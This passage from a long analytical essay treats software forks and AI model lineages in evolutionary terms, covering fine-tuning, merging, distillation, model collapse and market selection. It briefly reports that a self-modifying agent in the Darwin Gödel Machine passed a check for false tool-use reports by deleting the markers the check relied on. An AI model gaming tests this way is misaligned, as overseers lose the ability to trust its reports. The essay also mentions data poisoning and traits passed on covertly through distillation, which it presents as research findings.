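To become an independent lineage, a copied program needs people to maintain it. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved off open-source licences since 2018, but only five lasting forks. Some users may have accepted the new terms or switched to another product, but the code was free to copy in every case, and people with the time, money and motivation to maintain it were scarce.

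Older successes suggest that those people must come from the original project. Foster notes that contributors to the originals led the forks that produced the office suite LibreOffice and the database MariaDB. Contributors to XFree86 also led its fork X.Org, which provides the basis for windows and graphics on many Linux systems. X.Org began in 2004, again after a change of licence. XFree86 kept its name and all its code but died after developers and companies moved to the fork, so an original apparently needs a community as much as a fork does.

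OpenTofu's developers took over Terraform, a complicated program, without any of the people who had written it, so a fork does not need the original community. This is awkward for Nelson and Winter's view of routines as an organisation's memory. However, code may record more of what a maintainer needs to know than a manual records of what a baker needs to know, and OpenTofu's developers had also used Terraform before they forked it. All these cases fit the weaker claim that somebody has to assemble a group able to maintain the copy. Failed forks would be a better test of this claim, because if it is right, most of them ran short of maintainers or sponsors rather than good code.

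The parts of a project therefore pass to a fork in different ways. Copying the code takes nothing from the original. Maintainers can rarely work full-time on both projects, so when they move, the original loses them, as a law firm loses a departing partner. The fork has to win sponsors and users, and the original usually keeps the name. Hull and Mokyr, who treat ideas as replicators, could say that the code is a replicator copied without error, while the project is an interactor that people must build again for each fork. Hodgson and Knudsen would compare unused copies of the code to bicycles in a shed, which don't produce more bicycles by themselves.

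On either view, a fork's success is weak evidence that its code was better. Valkey and Redis began with the same code, so Valkey's early growth must have come from its licence, its contributors and the companies behind it. The code spread along with these advantages, much as green awnings could spread with overnight bread. Only the changes each team made after the split can make one program's code better than the other's.

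## Inheritance among AI models

Someone who downloads an open AI model gets an exact copy of its weights, just as someone who forks a program gets an exact copy of its code. But the weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so developers can't edit them as they edit code. To make a new model from an old one, they usually fine-tune it, merge it with others or distil it. Each method passes on something different:

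| Channel | What passes to the new model | How faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The whole model | Exactly |
| Quantisation | The weights, stored with less precision | Closely, especially for large models |
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, as a starting point | Most weights change only slightly, but behaviour can change a lot |
| Merging | A combination of several parents' weights | One parent's special skills may weaken |
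| Distillation | The parent's outputs, as training examples | Depends on the examples, and on whether the two models share a base |
| Reusing data or a recipe | Training text, code or settings | Loosely, because the new model learns its own weights |

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, point out that fine-tuning changes weights so little that a child model usually keeps its parent's artificial neurons in the same order. The child therefore starts with everything its parent learned in training, which is Lamarckian inheritance. A model can also inherit through several channels at once, for instance when developers merge two models and then fine-tune the result on the outputs of a third.

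### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the parent models that developers declared. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its 18 children were quantised copies, and only two of the 18 had children of their own. In the largest families, some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations.

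To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, task, languages and software library, as its DNA. They counted the terms in each record, gave more weight to rare terms and scored how much two records overlapped. For this comparison they used only fine-tuned models, so that each had a single parent.

Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs of models, and the likeness generally faded over the generations. But siblings, two models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more alike than parent and child.

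Random copying errors would normally make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose a record has ten entries, and each child changes each entry with a probability of 20%, independently of its siblings. On average, parent and child then agree on eight entries, while two siblings agree on the 6.4 that neither changed, plus at most 0.4 that both changed in the same way. If changes are independent and occur at a single rate, siblings can be more similar than parent and child only if children change more than half of the entries. But if every child changes the same two entries in the same way, siblings agree on all ten and each agrees with the parent on eight. Similarly, if one baker's apprentices all open shops in a town where customers want white bread, they may come to resemble one another more than their teacher.

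Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. Parent and child models had different licences in 15% of 320,065 cases and different tasks in 23%. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences to fit the changes as closely as possible, and 84% of licence changes ran forwards along that ordering. For tasks, the figure was 95%. Random changes would run forwards about half the time, or somewhat more because the researchers chose the ordering to fit the data.

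From parent to child, licences tended to change from restrictive, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Models that listed many languages had children that listed fewer, usually including English. The child's documentation was about half as long as the parent's.

This pattern points to directed variation. Developers choose what to change, and many want the same things, such as an English-language chatbot or a licence that customers will accept. The changes happen between parent and child, so they belong in the second term of Price's equation and don't require some models to leave more descendants than others. But a consistent direction doesn't prove that anyone expected an improvement. About 30% of derived models had descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated".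 Software that fills in records by itself would make siblings match even if their developers never thought about it.

A model's metadata doesn't determine how it behaves. A developer can change the licence without changing the weights, or retrain a model to behave quite differently without updating its metadata. The trees also omit undeclared relationships and treat different sizes of the same model, such as Alibaba's Qwen1.5, as separate families. The study therefore provides good evidence about how developers label and adapt models, but little evidence about whether models inherit behaviour.

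### Ancestry from weights and outputs

Weights and outputs are better evidence, and researchers can also use them to find undeclared parents. This matters because fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face named a parent when Horwitz and colleagues looked.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, inferred which models descend from which using only their weights. Their program measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models, since parent and child are usually close. Distance doesn't show which model came first, so the program also measures how common extreme weights are. Horwitz and colleagues found that extreme weights become more common while a model learns general abilities and less common while it specialises. So if one of two related models is a specialised version of the other, the one with more extreme weights is probably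 the parent. The program then looks for the tree with the shortest total distance, with a penalty for links that run against the direction suggested by the extreme weights.

On four sets of 105 image models whose parents were known, the program got between 83% and 100% of the links right, including their direction. It also reproduced the documented family tree of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, except that it made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. However, a person has to tell the program whether each model's training was general or specialised.

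Companies keep the weights of many models secret, but people can still compare their outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, did this for 111 open language models and 45 closed ones. They gave each model the beginnings of 128 texts and recorded how it continued each one, 32 times per text. They treated each beginning as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene, and then applied a measure from population genetics:

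*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²)

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two models' probabilities of giving a particular continuation, and the sums cover all the texts and continuations. *S* is 1 if the probabilities always match and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. For example, if one model continues a text with "bread" 80% of the time and "cake" 20%, and the other does so 60% and 40% of the time, *S* is 0.94 for that text.

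Yax and colleagues turned these similarities into family trees with a standard phylogenetic method. For five models from the Mistral family, the tree matched the declared parentage. When they used computer code instead of mathematical texts, the branches were right but the root was misplaced. The method also has trouble distinguishing shared weights from shared data. Different organisations had trained OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models separately, but the method put them close together, probably because all three had learned from versions of the same collection of web pages.

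Newer methods can test a suspected relationship more accurately. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, reduce a model's free-form answers to a fixed set of choices, so that differences in wording don't count. They tested 770 pairs from 56 public models. When they set the test to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 88% of the related ones. That is useful for checking one suspected model, but a search through 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 100 false alarms.

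Researchers need known model families to test such methods, so they depend on declared parentage. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses 455 models with documented links. But *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that declarations can be wrong without any intent to deceive. A developer may omit a parent or enter the wrong one, or a third party may re-upload the model. The methods may also do worse when developers have tried to hide a model's origins.

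Related models also behave alike. Horwitz and colleagues studied a family of 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B, of which 300 had scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Predicting a model's score from that of its nearest scored relative gave an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 8.5 for a method that ignored ancestry. Yax and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in benchmark scores from the similarity of models' outputs, even within families.

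The TruthfulQA result meets Lewontin's heredity condition for one kind of behaviour. It doesn't show that shared weights cause the similarity, because closely related models may also have the same developer or training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments can separate these causes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on the outputs of another that had an unusual trait. In one experiment, they gave the teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. A tendency to give harmful answers could spread in the same way.

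The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers can't have contained ordinary information that any model could learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues attribute the effect to the shared starting point. Two copies of a base model have their weights arranged in the same way, so when the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its weights move towards the teacher's. The student then also picks up other traits that depend on those weights. They proved that this happens for a single, sufficiently small training step.

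Distillation can therefore pass on traits that its examples don't seem to contain, but mainly between related models. The love of owls spread the way green awnings did among the bakeries, because it was passed on along with something else. In this case, though, inspecting what the student copied would not have revealed the trait.

### Retraining as drift

Training on another model's outputs can also lose information. If each generation learns only from the previous one's outputs, rare content disappears first and later models increasingly repeat the most common content. This is called model collapse, and Gilestro analyses it as drift.

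In his simplest model, knowledge consists of 1,000 items, some much more common than others. The child is trained on *n* samples of its parent's output and adopts the frequencies in those samples. If an item makes up one in 1,000 of the parent's outputs, a sample of 200 will probably miss it, and then the child can't pass it on, even though nothing has selected against it. The equations are the same as those for drift in a population of organisms, but the "individuals" are training samples, so the equations describe what happens within one lineage of models rather than competition between lineages.

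Gilestro measures diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. On average, diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* in each generation, where *n* is the number of samples per generation. With 200 samples, 61% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations and 8% after 500.

Adding *m* samples of real data in every generation stops the decline. If real samples are a small minority, diversity settles at:

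*H* = *H*\* × 2*m*/(2*m* + 1)

Here *H*\* is the diversity of the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two-thirds of it, and ten keep about 95%. The number of samples from the parent, *n*, does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel. A larger *n* slows drift, but it also makes the real samples a smaller share of the training set, so they do less to pull the child back towards the real data. Ten real samples would therefore keep about 95% of the diversity whether the training set held 200 samples or two million.

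Ten real examples may still not be enough to protect a model's knowledge, because this measure of diversity depends mainly on common items and can stay high while rare ones vanish. An item that occurs on average once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a set of 10,000, and it needs to appear in generation after generation. The choice of real data also matters. When Gilestro devoted a fixed number of real samples to one of ten topics, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when he spread the samples over all ten.

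These figures come from equations and simulations. Gilestro also trained a small image generator repeatedly on its own images of handwritten digits. The generator went from producing thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations, but kept all thirty when each generation's data included 10% real digits. This confirms that real data help, but not that the benefit depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the data.

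He did not test that rule in language models. The closest evidence he cites is a study of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in training data. About 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest. The study examined how a model acquires a behaviour but did not address how a lineage of models keeps it.

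### Why some merges beat every parent

Merging can restore an ability that one lineage has lost if another still has it. According to Horwitz and colleagues, merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. The descendants of merged language models also had about 30% more downloads than those of their unmerged siblings, but this may be because developers chose to merge models that were already popular.

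Gilestro tested merging in language models as well as in simulations. He trained three specialists from the same base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, by adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights) to the unchanged base. With a base of 0.5 billion parameters, merged models answered 65% of questions correctly overall, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 87% and 81%. Sexual reproduction has a similar advantage, because it can combine useful mutations that arose in different individuals, whereas in an asexual population the descendants of those individuals can only compete with each other.

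On harder tasks, averaging the adapters gave 41%, no better than the best specialist, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one gave 50%. Averaging three adapters reduces each specialist's changes to a third of their original strength. Averaging therefore hurts performance little when the base model can nearly do the tasks already, but more when success depends on what one parent specialist has learned.

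Merges failed badly when the parents had learned to answer the same question differently. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite conventions for sorting a list when the prompt didn't specify a direction. Across three runs, their merge scored 2% to 16% on the disputed questions, while the parents scored 23% to 25%. By contrast, when he trained specialists for longer on unrelated tasks, their merges got better.

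He then tried to predict the damage for 39 pairs of specialists. The more often two parents disagreed on the same questions, the worse their merge tended to do, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between their weights, which is useful for finding a model's parent, didn't predict the damage.

Repeated merging was riskier in Gilestro's experiment, which started three lineages from a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and trained each on a new skill in every generation, with each child continuing from its parent's adapter. After six generations, lineages that never merged scored 80%. Those that had to merge with another lineage every generation reached 65% and then fell to 27%. Skipping merges that would lower a lineage's score prevented the collapse, but the lineages that did this finished no higher than those that never merged.

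Conflicting answers don't fully explain the collapse, because it happened at about the same time whether Gilestro taught the conflicting skills in the first two generations or the last two. He also expects merges to fail when skills depend on one another, as overnight dough depends on the bakery's shifts, but he has shown this only in simulation.

### When model lineages would be Darwinian

Inheritance alone doesn't make model lineages Darwinian. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, makes the argument conditional. Model lineages form a Darwinian population if:

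- new models inherit substantial structure from old ones, such as weights, architecture or training data;
- inherited changes make lineages differ in which states of the world they can tell apart;
- the better a model is likely to do in use, the more likely people are to keep it, copy it or build on it;
- its success depends on how the whole model performs across its tasks.

Dalla Riva treats the training of a single model as development, like an animal's growth. Selection happens between finished models.

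The similarity between parents' and children's weights is good evidence for the first condition. The evidence for the second is indirect. Models' outputs differ measurably, but Dalla Riva notes that researchers can only estimate from samples which distinctions a large commercial model makes. The ancestry studies don't test the last two conditions, because showing that one model descends from another doesn't explain why someone chose that parent.

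Dalla Riva needs stronger assumptions to predict how such a population would change. People must choose parent models in proportion to the models' performance, a model's success must not depend on which rivals it has, and the tasks must stay roughly the same for a while. Selection would then tend to favour models that keep the distinctions their tasks require. He considers these assumptions more plausible in laboratory populations than in commercial markets and does not claim that today's models meet them.

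His own test used tiny language models trained on computer code. Each model inherited a training recipe that set what share of its training code kept its brackets. He selected models that predicted properly bracketed code better than code with scrambled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 47% to 89%, although he never selected on the recipe itself. So selection on behaviour can change what a lineage inherits, at least when an experimenter chooses the parents by a fixed test. Developers who choose a base model may also consider its price, licence or maker.

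## Selection, dominant designs and modularity among AI models

Downloads are concentrated in a tiny fraction of the available models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) examined downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once per model per day. The 2,875 models that ever ranked among a week's top 200 were about 0.15% of the models on the site but received 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads in total.

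### How fast the leaders change

Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI received 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of people began to adapt it, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, as models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team grew popular. These figures leave out models more than a year old, because some software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, so they are better for tracking new models than for measuring how long models last.

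Business use changes just as fast. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. In December 2025 the ten leading models handled about 60% of its tokens (pieces of text), and none of the ten had existed that February. Among open models, two from DeepSeek at first handled over half of the tokens, but Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that by late 2025 no model had more than about 25%.

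On Hugging Face, people's engagement with a new model lasts about six weeks on average. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, describe nomadic communities that move from one release to the next. Models can still leave many descendants, and by March 2026 developers had made more than 113,000 models from the Qwen family.

It is less clear which traits people select. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found the most consistent differences in their documentation. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a program using 31 features could identify the popular one 86% of the time. But long documentation may accompany popularity without causing it. Large companies can afford to write more of it, and developers whose models are already popular have more reason to.

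### Upgrades, switches and new demand

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival developers' models hardly changed. One model replaced another, but both were Anthropic's, so at the level of developers this was a firm changing itself, much as a steelmaker does when it retools a mill. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, grew quickly with no visible drop in the use of other models, so it seems to have attracted new demand.

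Companies also seem to upgrade models more often than they switch developers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) quotes a survey in which 66% of corporate teams had moved to a newer model from a developer they already used, while 11% had changed developers. Yet Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models rose from 24% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. In a growing market, shares can change even if few customers switch, because customers can add a second developer without leaving the first, and new customers can favour a different developer from existing ones.

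A developer's share can also fall while use of its models grows. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter nearly tripled between January and July 2026, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens. But use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold, so the four companies' combined share fell from 62% to 23%.

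That drop would look different if measured by spending. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. If every token outside the four companies' closed models cost a tenth as much as theirs, the four would still receive about three-quarters of the spending. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly software developers, who may switch models more readily than a bank or a hospital would.

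Nobody has yet divided the improvement in the models people use into selection and within-developer change. Demirer and colleagues provide a measure of the total improvement. In their data, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on an index of benchmarks in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 at the end of the year. Dividing this increase raises the same problems as in other industries. Suppose two developers each have half the market with models that score 0.30. One releases a model that scores 0.50, moves all its users to it and raises its share to 60%. The average rises to 0.42. If Price's equation is applied to developers, the whole 0.12 counts as within-developer change, although a sixth of it comes from the developer's larger share. If the equation is applied to models, the gain appears as the replacement of an old model by a new one.

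A proper decomposition would need monthly records of what each customer used for each kind of task, across marketplaces, cloud services and the developers' own products. Without them, researchers can't distinguish among upgrades, switches and new demand. They would also need scores for every model on the same tasks, and would need to know when customers had to change models because a developer had withdrawn the old one. Existing estimates of market share aren't directly comparable. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) cites one source that puts Anthropic at 32% of corporate use, and another that finds about one in four companies in its card-spending data pay for an Anthropic subscription.

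### How much faster learning and search can be

When a developer replaces its own model, it usually expects the new one to do better, so the change is directed variation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, models how much faster such variation can be than selection alone.

Chains of bakeries can illustrate their abstract model. Before each summer, every shop commits to selling either ice cream or hot pies. In a hot summer, the ice-cream shops each open several new branches and the pie shops close. In a cold summer, the reverse happens. A chain that sells only ice cream will disappear in the first cold summer. If 60% of summers are hot, the chain that grows fastest in the long run commits 60% of its shops to ice cream.

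If *p* is the chance of a hot summer and *f* is the fraction of a chain's shops that sell ice cream, the growth it loses by having the wrong mix is:

Growth lost = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Suppose 40% of summers used to be hot, 60% now are, and a chain still has 40% of its shops selling ice cream. The divergence is then 0.081, so the chain's long-run growth factor is about 8% lower than it could be.

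In the Darwinian version, chains never change their mix. One shop in 10,000 belongs to a chain that already has the right mix, and the industry adapts only as that chain outgrows the rest. In the Lamarckian version, the other chains also learn, closing 10% of the gap in each generation and passing on what they have learned. In the agent-directed version, they first try out random variants of their mix, each of which closes up to half the gap. An evaluator picks the best variant, and the chain then learns as before. Lo and Zhao simulated each version 200,000 times and recorded the average number of generations it took to reduce the lost growth:

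| Process | To 10% of its initial level | To 1% of its initial level |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Selection is slow here mainly because the right mix starts out rare. It takes 125 generations to remove 90% of the loss, but only 20 more to remove 99%.

The ranking holds in the long run if learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the growth lost at the start. The threshold in this example is 7.8%. If learning closed only 5% of the gap per generation, selection would eventually reduce the loss at a faster rate, but learning would still bring the loss down to 1% in about 45 generations, long before selection did.

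The model favours learning and search because every lesson and every variant moves towards the right mix, whereas real developers often try things that make an AI model worse. It also puts selection at a disadvantage by leaving out mutation, so if no chain starts with the right mix, selection can never produce it. The ratio of 145 generations to 6 is therefore little evidence of how fast real AI systems could improve.

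### Searching for the wrong thing

The model's result about mistaken targets is more useful. If the evaluator prefers variants closer to 30% ice cream when 60% is best, the chain approaches 30% as fast as it would have approached 60%, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. The score the evaluator gives it keeps improving while its lost growth rises from 0.081 to 0.192. With a target of 50%, its lost growth would fall, but only to 0.02.

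Selection among chains can still correct the mistake, because customers reward the right mix whatever the evaluator prefers. But this works only if some chain already has that mix. It is slowest when the target is nearly right, because the better chain then has only a small advantage. Users could provide this independent check on AI models, but only for faults they can notice.

Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. One agent got a perfect score on a test for whether agents report using tools they never ran, by removing the markers the test used to detect such false reports.

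### Is the transformer a dominant design?

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central component, attention, lets the network weigh every part of a text against every other part. To pass Anderson and Tushman's test, the transformer needs over half of new sales for at least four years. *Economies of Open Intelligence* offers a rough substitute, the shares of downloads that went to different architectures among the most popular models:

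| Architecture | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers that encode text, for search and sorting | 76.8% | 43.4% | 37.7% | 32.8% |
| Transformers that generate text, as in chatbots | 8.1% | 7.4% | 10.2% | 20.8% |
| Transformers with both an encoder and a decoder | 11.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Speech transformers | 0.8% | 3.8% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| Diffusion networks, mainly for images | 0.1% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
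| Convolutional networks, mainly for images | 0.1% | 11.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Older recurrent networks | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Together, the four kinds of transformer had 98% of downloads up to 2022 and between 60% and 66% in each later period. The transformer therefore meets the test for a dominant design, if downloads can stand in for sales. Its lead is largest in text, where the recurrent networks it replaced have almost disappeared. But no single kind of transformer has had half of downloads since 2022, so the result depends on how broadly one defines the design, as it did for cars and video recorders.

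The history also fits Anderson and Tushman's finding that the first version of a breakthrough does not become the standard. The original transformer had both an encoder and a decoder, and models with both now account for less than 5% of downloads.

The transformer's main weakness is that the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of a text's length. State-space models such as Mamba avoid this by carrying forward a running summary of the text. Some developers now combine the two approaches in hybrid models. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, both released in autumn 2025, keep attention in a minority of their layers and use methods that need less computation in the rest. The download records end before either came out, so they cannot show how far hybrids have spread. If hybrids take over, people could disagree about whether the dominant design has survived or been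 replaced, depending on whether they regard attention as its core part.

Transformers may also have won partly through lock-in. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that 80% of models derived from other models used one software library, Hugging Face's Transformers. A developer with a new architecture has to show that it works and also persuade people to support it in such tools. A fair test of merit would compare transformers with rival architectures that had received similar amounts of training and engineering.

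### Do AI architectures evolve like fruit flies?

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) makes the bolder claim that AI architectures follow the same statistical laws as living things. Its main evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or change one part of a model and measure the effect on performance. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 publications. In the 568 that removed a whole component, performance got worse in 68%, stayed about the same in 19% and improved in 13%.

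Spiro compares these results with the effects of mutations in viruses, yeast, fruit flies and other organisms. Most mutations with a noticeable effect are harmful, a few are very harmful, and 1% to 6% are beneficial. He concludes that the overall pattern is the same and that the higher figure of 13% measures the advantage of human foresight over blind mutation.

The comparison is weak. For most organisms Spiro had no data on individual mutations, so he generated artificial samples from published summaries. Fruit flies come closest to AI in the shape of the curve, but a virus comes closest in the proportions of harmful, neutral and beneficial changes. Spiro also says that one number describing the curve, 0.65 for AI, falls within the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, when it is above that range.

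The 13% is doubtful too. Among 140 ablations that Spiro collected by hand, none improved performance, compared with 15% of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. He attributes the difference to the hand-collected cases all being removals of components, but the 568 cases behind the 13% were all removals too. Ablations are also a poor measure of foresight, because researchers usually remove a part to show that it was needed, not because they expect the model to improve. A better measure would record all the changes that engineers proposed as improvements and count how many worked.

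Spiro reports two further parallels. New architectures appeared in bursts, with peaks in 2017 and 2021, and their cumulative number follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142. He had counted 125 by 2024, so the curve predicts only about 17 more, which can be tested against later counts. He also lists 14 features, including attention, that different research groups invented three to five times. But AI researchers read one another's papers, so some groups may have borrowed these features rather than invented them independently.

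He concedes that deliberately damaged software shows a similar pattern of effects, so the pattern may be common to all complicated systems. Removing parts from an airliner, for example, would usually make it worse. The ablations still suggest that a trained model's parts depend heavily on one another, which affects how easily people can recombine them.

### Which parts people can swap

Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, and no designer sets rules for what one part may pass to another. So an engineer can't take the part that does arithmetic out of one model and fit it into another. The ability may be spread across many layers, and the second model's layers have learned to work with different internal values.

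Adapters avoid this by leaving the base model's weights unchanged. The base acts as a set of design rules, because an adapter works only with the base it was trained for. Models made by fine-tuning only a small set of weights, which include adapters, accounted for 0.7% of downloads up to 2022 and 8.8% in 2025. Merged models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. People evidently find it more useful to attach parts to a model than to blend whole models.

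The software around a model is easier to change. Taboga lists what a customer buys along with the weights: the program that runs the model as an agent, its tools, its connections to outside information, the computers that run it and contractual guarantees. A company that publishes the weights provides none of these by doing so. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and had to pause new subscriptions within days because it lacked computing capacity.

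Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two rivals that mainly sell models, fell by 35% and 17% around the release of Kimi K3. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other businesses, lost about 1%. Other news also moved markets that week, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that a company that supplies only one module is the easiest to replace.

Even a whole model can serve as a module, because OpenRouter lets a program call hundreds of models through one standard interface. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that four popular apps each used a mix of models. But most companies that use several models through Microsoft's cloud send more than 90% of their work to one. Hidden dependencies may be part of the reason, since instructions refined for one model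 may work badly with another.

Recombination should therefore be fastest in agent software. A programmer can add a tool or change the model in minutes, test the result and undo it if it fails. The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites the agent's code without changing the model's weights. Adapters should recombine more slowly, and only among models with the same base, which gives popular bases such as Qwen an advantage. Combining the training methods of two unrelated models should be slowest, because each attempt requires a new training run.

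Descent will also be hardest to trace where recombination is fastest. An agent's model, tools and instructions can come from different developers, and its owner can replace each at a different time.
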